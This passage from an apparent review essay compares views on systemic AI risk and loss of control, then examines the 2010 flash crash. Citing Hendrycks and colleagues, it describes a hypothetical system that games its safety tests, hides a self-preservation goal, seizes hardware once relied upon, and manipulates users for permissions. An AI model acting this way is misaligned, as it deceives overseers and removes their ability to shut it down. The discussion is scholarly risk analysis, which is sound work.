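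Shulman expects leaders to be more careful, because their own lives would be at stake and few of them would need to agree. In the 2021 discussion, he estimated that the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced roughly two-fifths of the world's output. These countries regulate companies and invade small countries for much weaker reasons than imminent extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Shulman added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone stopped them.

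He also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put at least a 10 per cent chance on rival cultures gradually giving up control this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3 per cent on a single AI power taking over the world. Nobody in the discussion derived such figures from data.

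### Serving the institution or the person in charge

Greenblatt assumes that people control organisations. Kulveit thinks this is only partly true even now. A chief executive or prime minister receives money and status, and in exchange spends much of their time serving the organisation's own needs. Kulveit therefore expects AI systems inside institutions to serve the institutions rather than the people nominally in charge.

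He gave Davidson the example of HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs duties in the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in these duties and could spend the revenue. The authority still bears his name, but he has no real say in what it collects. In an automated economy, people might similarly receive income on paper but have little influence over how it is raised or used.

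Kulveit sees two possibilities for governments. If AI systems serve the state as a whole, officials will end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If the systems serve one person, such as the American president, the republic will turn into a personal dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would fight. Davidson asked why officials who saw the first outcome coming wouldn't change the systems' goals, and why AI loyal to a state would neglect the state's formal duty to protect its people. Kulveit had suggested to Greenblatt that an AI adviser might confirm the danger but decline to help with drastic reform, because the law forbade it and other government systems were watching.

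In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud also used the example of monarchy, asking how kings who once owned everything became figureheads with little freedom to act. A reader of Davidson's post objected that kings rarely lost power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, a revolution removed James II, and the French executed Louis XVI. British kings then gave up their remaining power peacefully when Parliament asked. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others, which is much closer to the traditional fear than to gradual disempowerment.

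According to a further comment, persuasion is a better parallel. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire partly because nobody who flattered aristocrats was as witty, and some aristocrats were sincerely convinced. But AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If people's defenders funded only 1 per cent of AI-written material, that material might still hold readers' attention as well as the other 99 per cent.

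The history of kings shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it. But the power kings lost passed to ministers, parliaments and voters, so this history is weak evidence that people as a whole can lose power.

### Income without work

Davidson argues that aligned AI would leave at least a small group of people in power. The first reason is that some people would still own capital after people stopped earning wages, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, people could easily make more copies, and competition among the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax whatever the AI systems still earned.

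Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people who still had most of the money, since they would decide which books, films and companions sold. He also sees nothing wrong with handing decisions to AI that is aligned and more competent than people. Doing so might even increase people's control over what happens to them.

Duvenaud replied that ownership gives less protection than this suggests. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. He attributed this mostly to consumer protection law and other regulation, not misalignment. Another reader answered that the same laws would probably restrict AI systems at least as much. If so, the rules would favour people allowed to invest, which supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth.

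Duvenaud's point about theft is harder to answer. Someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. Davidson rightly noted that everyone's property already depends on the state, but wages let people support themselves if the state fails them, and an owner without work would have lost that fallback.

Krueger raises the case of the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose power if truthful AI told them what was coming. Krueger can imagine such a leader accepting a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI could do as it pleased. Once some leaders accepted, the others would also have to seek power in the short term, or have none left later. Krueger says this could happen without misaligned AI. Davidson suspects it would require misalignment, because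 a leader with an aligned system could hand power to something that represented human interests.

Davidson also tried to construct a scenario in which researchers had solved alignment and everyone lost power anyway. In it, customers and governments prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering truthful systems and eventually deceive their own staff about it. He found this more convincing than he had expected. But AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and a company's employees would have good reasons to want honest answers. He guesses that such cases are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

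### How much depends on the word "aligned"

Kulveit believes that gradual disempowerment could happen even with systems that do "what the developer wants and approves" and settle conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson accepted this definition of "aligned" for the sake of argument and still disagreed, so the dispute is partly about the world. But other participants used the word in ways that change the argument:

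| Meaning of "aligned" | What follows |
|---|---|
| The system tries to do what its principal wants (Christiano) | The principal gets a warning, but rivals may still fail to agree |
| The system keeps its principal content with each decision, given the competition (Critch) | Warnings may stop when the principal stops checking |
| The system serves the institution that runs it (Kulveit) | The people nominally in charge may be unable to act on a warning |
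| Researchers know how to align systems, whether or not anyone pays for it (Krueger) | Competition may still fill the economy with misaligned systems |

If everyone adopted Christiano's meaning of alignment and applied it to the systems people use, the production web scenario would end differently, because loyal systems would not let their owners starve without warning them. The drift that Critch describes would count as misalignment, although competition would still help to explain why people tolerated it. Rivals could still fail to agree even if they all understood the danger, or knowingly accept a risk because others were accepting it. The case that aligned AI would prevent these outcomes is therefore strongest for disasters that the principals did not foresee.

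Alignment offers the least protection to people who have no AI acting on their behalf. *Extreme power concentration* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and warns that this could produce states that no longer answer to their citizens. Greenblatt believes that with aligned AI some people would keep control and could cheaply support everyone else, but he doesn't think the typical person should find that reassuring.

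## The case that systemic pressure is a slow route to loss of control

Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether competition or misalignment would be to blame for the production web. Other writers blame both. They argue that competition pushes people to give power to AI systems they don't fully trust, and that a misaligned or faulty system then does damage with it. If they are right, systemic risk and loss of control are two stages of one process, with the first leading to the second.

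### Slow build-up and sudden collapse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Writers on AI have usually pictured such a catastrophe as a single event. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent system built to make paperclips acquires more and more computers and factories, and gets rid of the people who might switch it off. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

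Her illustration is set in 2040, when AI assistants run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and fake video have made it almost impossible to debate public questions rationally. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids and communications. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Trading programs make markets more volatile, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

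Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks, which had made only minor errors in calmer times, start to fail. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

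The earlier harms matter in this scenario because they take away society's means of recovering from the attack. It is less clear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is evidence only that a shock can spread everywhere, and most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

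The scenario also ends in ruin rather than with AI in charge. Kasirzadeh doesn't say who launched the cyberattack. If a hostile state did, people may never have lost control of an AI system, and a long blackout would presumably stop most AI systems too. If a misaligned AI system did, the scenario would combine the two kinds of risk. But Kasirzadeh says they have "fundamentally different causal mechanisms". A decisive catastrophe starts with one superintelligence, reaches every part of society and accelerates in one direction, whereas an accumulative one starts with many ordinary systems, spreads through particular sectors and builds up as the disruptions interact. Her paper therefore helps explain how a society could become fragile, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the two risks are the same.

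*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, treats Kasirzadeh's scenario as a form of gradual disempowerment. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies "accumulative" to the effects of everyday AI use, and warns that slow harm is harder to recognise and to trace to a cause.

### Races as a cause of rogue AI

A more direct link between the two risks comes from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They sort catastrophic risks by cause:

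| Source of risk | Type of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies automate retaliation because they fear a surprise attack |
| Organisational risks | Accidental | A careless developer lets a dangerous model leak |
| Rogue AI | Internal | A system hides its real goals until nobody can stop it |

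"Environmental" here means the pressures around a decision-maker, not nature. One disaster can have several of these causes. For example, a company in a race might spend less on information security, which would make it easier for someone malicious to obtain its model. A hurried research team might also mistake progress in capability for progress in safety. More powerful models would then arrive before anyone had learned to control them, and the company might lose control of one. Hendrycks and colleagues think failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

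They imagine military leaders who estimate that deploying more autonomous weapons would bring a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back would bring a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. The leaders may well accept the 10 per cent risk. If automation removed all danger of defeat, only a leader who considered loss of control more than about ten times as bad as defeat would refuse. If two rivals both accepted, and their risks were independent, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one lost control. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how a leader could knowingly deploy a system that might be uncontrollable.

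Real companies have faced the same pressure. Boeing hurried out an updated airliner with new flight-control software to compete with Airbus. Testing and pilot training were inadequate, and two crashes killed 346 people. This is good evidence that competition can put an unsafe automated system into service, but weaker evidence about loss of control, because regulators were able to ground the aircraft afterwards.

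Competition might also make AI systems less scrupulous. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. Where cheating is profitable and hard to detect, firms using the less scrupulous system may do better, and other firms may copy them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as natural selection, which requires only that systems differ, that later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and that some spread faster than others. If they are right, this explains how firms that served their shareholders could end up with harmful goals, which the production web story left unclear.

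Hendrycks and colleagues use "selfish" for any trait that expands the influence of AI at people's expense, so the word covers even a system that does a job well enough to replace the person who did it. Competition almost certainly favours systems that are selfish in this sense, but that doesn't mean it favours deceptive ones. Customers dislike being cheated, so whether deception helps a system compete depends largely on how often they would find out.

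### How a society becomes vulnerable

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues divide the process most clearly into stages. In their account, economic and strategic pressure tends to expand where people use AI systems, what tools and connections the systems have, and what they may do without asking. Eventually society may enter a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. A catalyst, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, would then be enough to trigger one. For this reason Stix and colleagues think the danger would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and they consider it highly likely that society would face a loss-of-control threat at some point.

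That conclusion depends on how long the vulnerability lasts and whether people learn. Suppose the chance of a catalyst is 1 per cent a year. Over 70 years, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99^70 ≈ 0.51,

or about half. If experience halved the annual chance every decade, the total would be only about 18 per cent.

Safety engineers know a similar pattern from older technologies. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson's work, describe how controls decay when an organisation that has had no accidents becomes complacent, or when its operators rely on an outdated picture of the process they supervise. The weaknesses stay hidden until some event exposes several at once. Investigators often make the mistake of addressing only that event. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits, which can give warning before control fails.

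War could speed up this decay. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not direct fights between great powers. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. In such conflicts, commanders short of time and resources might deploy an AI system before it has been made safe. A government short of officials might also let AI take over intelligence or administrative work, which would give a misaligned system more information and authority.

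Faults would also be harder to deal with. Monitors might have no reliable information from the war zone. If they did notice damage, they might be unable to establish that an AI system had caused it. Even if they could, perhaps nobody would have the legal authority, physical access or security to shut the system down.

Kempkey and colleagues also give reasons to doubt all this. Armies may prefer slow, predictable systems when a mistake could lose a battle. Making systems safer might reduce their performance only slightly. Satellite images and AI analysis of public information could make war zones easier to monitor. Kempkey and colleagues call this hypothesis the most speculative of their three and don't estimate the size of the effect. None of the recent loss-of-control incidents they cite happened on a battlefield; they come from the UK AI Security Institute and an OpenAI model evaluation.

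### What dependence does to a fault

Institutions also affect how much damage a misaligned system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues tell a story about a company that tests a new AI system thoroughly and trains it until it passes. The system has learned to pass the tests, but its real goal is to preserve itself. It is helpful at first, because otherwise the company would shut it down. Users come to trust it, give it more power and supervise it less. Once so many people rely on it that shutting it down would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware and begins to pursue goals they wouldn't approve of.

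The system has its hidden goal from the start, but in the first week the company could have switched it off at little cost. Dependence on the system turns the fault into a catastrophe. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against using AI where shutting it down would be very expensive, such as in critical infrastructure.

A misaligned system could also increase the dependence. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more tools and permissions. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to help decide which other systems people build and how to modify them. Each grant of power would then make the next easier to obtain. If these predictions about more advanced systems are right, a slow handover might end in an irreversible loss of control.

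### What the word "accident" hides

Krueger (2023) objects to calling the result an accident when a company releases a dangerous system to keep up with its rivals. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), he expects developers to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, and thinks some of them will know the danger. "Accident" makes the harm sound unforeseeable and excuses the people responsible, while "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. Krueger argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. He considers most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change, and he doesn't restrict "structural" to cases in which AI stays under control.

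Readers disagreed about the word "accident". The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular is at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that blame would lead people to think developers need only be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, wanted a simple way to explain to newcomers that AI might kill everyone even though the people who turned it on didn't want that. Krueger later clarified that he objects mainly to presenting accident and misuse as the only two possibilities.

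Krueger's question about what people knew is more useful for tracing the influence of competition than Byrnes's question about what they intended. An unforeseeable fault might occur in any laboratory, hurried or not. But people who knowingly accept a risk usually have a reason, and fear of a rival is a common one.

### One process or two

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, although both leave people unable to direct AI. Gradual loss of control arises from feedback among many agents, so there may be no single faulty system to find, and the opportunities to intervene differ from those in the sudden case.

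Each risk can also occur without the other. In Critch and Russell's example, hiring software traps people in unemployment without any system escaping control. A developer with no rivals could still build a system that deceived it. This rules out the strongest version of the view, that systemic risk and loss of control are the same thing, but the first could still cause the second. Doctors distinguish high blood pressure from strokes, even though one often leads to the other, because they need to measure and treat both.

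If the causal version is right, the chance of losing control this way is the product of two other chances. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that competition gives AI systems enough power to take control, and a 20 per cent chance that one of those systems is misaligned enough to do so. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent. Eliminating either cause would eliminate this risk. Halving the chance of misalignment would reduce it by 5 percentage points, but by only 1 point if people had already cut the chance of AI systems gaining that much power from 50 to 10 per cent.

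If systemic risk were wholly separate, progress on alignment would leave it untouched. If loyal AI could resolve rivalries by itself, easing competition would add little once alignment was solved. On the causal view, work on either problem reduces the same danger, and is worth most while the other problem is severe. (Ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues include, would leave some risk even with perfect alignment.)

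Incident records could be used to test this view. If it is right, developers with a close rival should cut more testing and grant their systems wider permissions than developers without one. The same fault should do more harm in organisations that have no other way to do the work, and investigators should often find that staff already knew about several of the weaknesses involved. If serious incidents were just as common and as harmful where nobody was in a hurry and backups existed, that would count against the view. Predicting a wider collapse is harder, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulated disruptions are approaching a dangerous threshold.

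## The case that existing institutions can cope, and where the four views part

All three views so far expect AI to take over much of the work of running companies and governments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay in charge of that work, and they think familiar tools can deal with most of what goes wrong. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and left time for laws and habits to change. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

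Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about systemic risk than about loss of control. Their list of systemic risks includes job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. These harms come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discuss, because further research might show that its true probability is zero.

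### Why adoption may be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slower process of organisations learning to use those products. Electricity, for example, did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners didn't gain much from replacing the steam engine with an electric generator until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

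Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. A sepsis-prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. This example is also evidence against the claim that safety concerns slow adoption, since hospitals were already using the tool when the fault was found.

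The number of people who use AI can also overstate how much they rely on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Programmers have since taken up AI agents very quickly, but Narayanan argues in the conference lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) that organisations have barely begun to adapt. He estimates that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work, with the rest spent deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, an engineer would finish a project in two-thirds of the time, a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

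Narayanan also reports that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. If an agent that completes 70 per cent of tasks succeeds at the same tasks every time, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten, someone has to check all its work.

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted the forecast of slow economic effects because growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Those figures fit the forecast, but they are weak evidence of how widely AI is used, because electricity was in wide use long before it showed up in the productivity statistics.

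Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity, such as AI that builds better AI, could break the pattern of earlier technologies, but he doubts that it would change everything at once. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Narayanan was still defending his view in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

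### Races that regulation ended

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that rivals often compete by cutting safety, as happened in the United States in steamboats, mining, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. Customers can seldom judge how safe a product is, nor workers how safe a workplace is, so careless firms could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. They say each of these races ended once regulation made the firms bear that cost. Governments can do this with inspections, liability for harm, or labels that show customers what they are buying. These measures have the same effect as the fine in the two-firm example.

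Narayanan and Kapoor's main recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had the best safety record and did well. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose test car had killed someone, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these results. But they compare only four companies, and it was not yet clear how much the fourth, Tesla, would suffer for its own aggressive approach. The example also may not carry over to systemic risks, because a crash has an obvious victim and usually an obvious culprit.

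Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a counterexample to their own argument. Competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. The production web looks more like social media, because each company's products are cheap and good and the harm comes from all the companies together.

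Narayanan and Kapoor expect little racing between countries over civilian AI, because an accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where fear of accidents at home produced a powerful backlash. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics.

### Limits on power, and resilience

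On loss of control, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has to change the world. Many alignment researchers assume that very capable systems will gain power, and try to make sure they use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems gaining it. Engineers already know how to give a program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, monitor it, and cut it off automatically when it passes a set limit.

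Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend human approval for every decision. They concede that in most settings the reviewer would become a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor would win. Similar competitive pressure ends the board meetings in Critch's story. They answer that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That should protect a firm from errors that hurt its own business, but the production web harms everyone else.

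Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience as a general policy, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it wherever it starts. They reject nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in few hands through measures such as licences or bans on freely downloadable models. If many products depended on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Narayanan and Kapoor see wider access to AI as a remedy for this risk, but they admit that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

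Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger, because AI can develop abilities that surprise its developers. They answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), drawing on the history of computer security. When malicious software first spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders responded with automated testing, better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.

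But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can use AI without waiting for organisations to adapt, and that schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and blame veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. This is a large concession, because their argument relies on existing institutions. The argument supports the claim that these institutions could cope if they improved, but it doesn't show that they will cope.

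### Protest and reversal

People outside government can also force corrections. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, each loss of human influence helps to bring on the next, and hardly anyone fights back. Feedback can also work the other way, as when job losses lead to strikes and strikes lead to limits on AI. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI.

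Jedlička lists five groups of social mechanisms that could redirect events:

- Interpretation and performativity: people act on what they believe about AI, and a belief can bring about its own truth, as when rumours that a bank will fail cause a run that ruins it.
- Mobilisation and countermobilisation: people who lose work or freedom organise against AI, while people whose living depends on it organise to defend it.
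- Path dependence and lock-in: early choices become hard to undo, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks.
- Divergence between regimes: the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI spreads through them at different speeds.
- Attachment and reactance: some people bond with AI companions, while others push back against systems that seem to threaten their freedom.

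These mechanisms might combine in what Jedlička calls a social singularity, an upheaval that starts because people expect superintelligent AI and changes how the technology develops. If many people believed a forecast of disaster, their response could then help prevent it.

Jedlička makes a smooth decline look less likely, but he doesn't show that the people resisting it would win. Lock-in and attachment would make AI harder to remove. The machine-breakers often had only a brief effect, and he accepts that a failed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades. He also warns that having escaped technological traps in the past doesn't guarantee that we will escape the next one.

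Another difficulty for Jedlička's criticism is that strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that employers and states will stop needing people. The criticism is therefore strongest for the early years of automation, when employers still need workers' labour.

### Late rules and rival states

Regulation has often followed harm. In the early decades of the car, manufacturers were not yet responsible for safety, and new curbs on automated trading came after the flash crash. A society can learn from a disaster only if it is still able to learn afterwards, and after a loss of control it might not get a second attempt.

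Whether existing institutions can cope also depends on how fast harms grow. If a harm grows by 20 per cent a year and a law to address it takes five years to pass, the harm will be about 2.5 times as large by then. If it doubles every year, it will be 32 times as large. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because they know that rules lag behind technology, but much of their case depends on slow adoption. If AI spread faster than they expect, the kind of regulation that worked for steamboats might arrive too late.

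Rivalry between states is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to answer, because no regulator can fine a country for removing its safety checks. In 2025 they saw no sign that governments were rushing to adopt AI carelessly to beat their rivals, though they accepted that a great-power conflict could lead to this. Accidents can also cross borders, as when fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster spread across much of Europe. And their argument leaves out military AI, where fear of a rival is probably strongest. Their case is most convincing for civilian industries within one country, where people can see the harm and a court or regulator can make someone pay for it.

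### Four questions that divide the views

Each view implies different answers to four questions:

| Question | Separate category | Aligned AI prevents it | Slow route to loss of control | Institutions cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can obedient systems jointly cause harm? | Yes, up to the permanent loss of human influence | Yes, mainly to people with no AI acting for them, but not a disaster that their principals would dread | Yes, but the worst harm needs a misaligned or faulty system as well | Yes, and it may be serious, but it probably won't threaten humanity's existence |
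| Can rivals who see the danger restrain themselves? | Rarely, unless something changes the conditions they compete under | Usually, because AI advisers warn them and help them bargain | Not reliably, and some will knowingly use systems they don't trust | Companies will once regulators make them pay, and countries have little reason to race over civilian safety |
| Do institutions correct course in time? | Less and less, as they stop needing people | Yes, if they have aligned AI to advise them | Sometimes, but they may fix the latest fault and stay vulnerable | Usually, though often after some harm, because adoption takes decades |
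| Do the two risks need different remedies? | Yes: alignment for loss of control, and changes to competition and institutions for systemic risk | Mostly not, because alignment does the most about both | They overlap, because easing competition and improving alignment reduce the same danger | Resilience helps with both, but restricting access to AI may reduce one risk and increase the other |

On all four views, obedient AI systems could cause some harm. The views differ over whether anyone could still undo it. Evidence about how rivals behave once they see a danger, and how quickly institutions react, would therefore help settle the disagreement more than another example of obedient systems causing harm.

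## Crashes and collusion among trading and pricing algorithms

Financial markets are a good place to look for that evidence because programs have traded there for decades, exchanges record every trade, and regulators can later work out who sold what to whom. Markets also show two opposite harms. Programs can react too strongly to one another and cause a crash, or they can stop competing and keep prices high.

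### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, bad economic news from Europe made American investors nervous, and by mid-afternoon share indices were down more than 4 per cent. They then fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the two agencies that regulate American futures and share markets.

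The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The busiest traders there were high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and sell many times a minute and seldom hold a large position. The timeline below uses Eastern time and combines the official account with a trade-press summary, FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and Senate testimony by Duffy (2010) on behalf of CME, the company that runs the E-mini market.

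| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3 per cent, and traders who buy it while selling shares carry the fall into the share market |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grow by only about 200 |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini drops 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's computers halt trading for five seconds |
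| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and soon begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back where it was before the drop, and most shares have recovered |

The fund group wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that this rule was flawed because the program's own sales raised trading volume, which made it sell faster.

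High-frequency traders raised the volume further by passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded 27,000 contracts just before the halt but found almost no new buyers. A target of 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume would still have called for about 2,400 more sales in the next minute. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were waiting, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. Sales of 1,100 contracts, worth about $55 million, were then enough to push the price down by more than 1 per cent.

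The halt was an automatic safeguard that people had designed in advance. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, which gave buyers time to come back. An auction then set a new opening price.

Individual share prices were disrupted more severely. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and these added to the selling. The sudden price moves had also crossed the safety thresholds in many trading firms' systems. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that those firms withdrew from the market. With so few genuine offers left, some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

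Each firm was sensible to stop trading and check its data, but every firm that stopped left fewer buyers for the others, which made things worse. The exchange's halt helped because it stopped everyone at once, so nobody had to sell into a market with no buyers.

### What the high-frequency traders did and didn't cause

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how much each traded and held. Some accounts bought and sold all day without building up a large position, and they classed the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders. Those 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

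High-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had before. The statistical relationship between their purchases and price movements didn't change as prices fell, and they kept to their usual limits. Their combined position didn't exceed about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could absorb an order for 75,000.

So high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they did add to it. Shortly before the halt, they rapidly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, as the price dropped sharply. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash by trading immediately, before slower participants could, which left those participants with worse prices.

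Researchers still disagree about other parts of what happened. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund group's program never sent orders that would execute immediately. A later study found that about half of the program's orders were of this type, and suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). By the one-agent test, that is only partly right. If the fund group had set a minimum price or spread its sale over the whole day, the market would probably have fallen that afternoon without crashing. Removing one of the 16 high-frequency traders would have made little difference. The crash required both a badly designed instruction and a market in which one seller's mistake could lead to a general collapse.

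The crash also gives some support to people who expect aligned AI to prevent such harm. The selling program followed its instructions but sold at prices its owner can hardly have wanted. A more capable system, equally aligned with its owner, might have stopped and asked. It is harder to say what a better-aligned high-frequency trading program would have done differently, since selling quickly and keeping positions small protected its owner.

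### How a fall can feed itself

Some investors have to sell when prices fall. They may have bought shares with borrowed money that the lender now wants back, or they may use a program that sells after a set loss. Their sales push prices down further, which forces others to sell.

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose bad news takes 2 per cent off share prices, and each fall triggers enough selling to cause a further fall *k* times as large. Adding up the falls gives

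2% + 2% × k + 2% × k² + … = 2% / (1 − k),

provided that *k* is less than 1. (For simplicity, this measures every fall against the starting price.)

| k | Total fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 20% |

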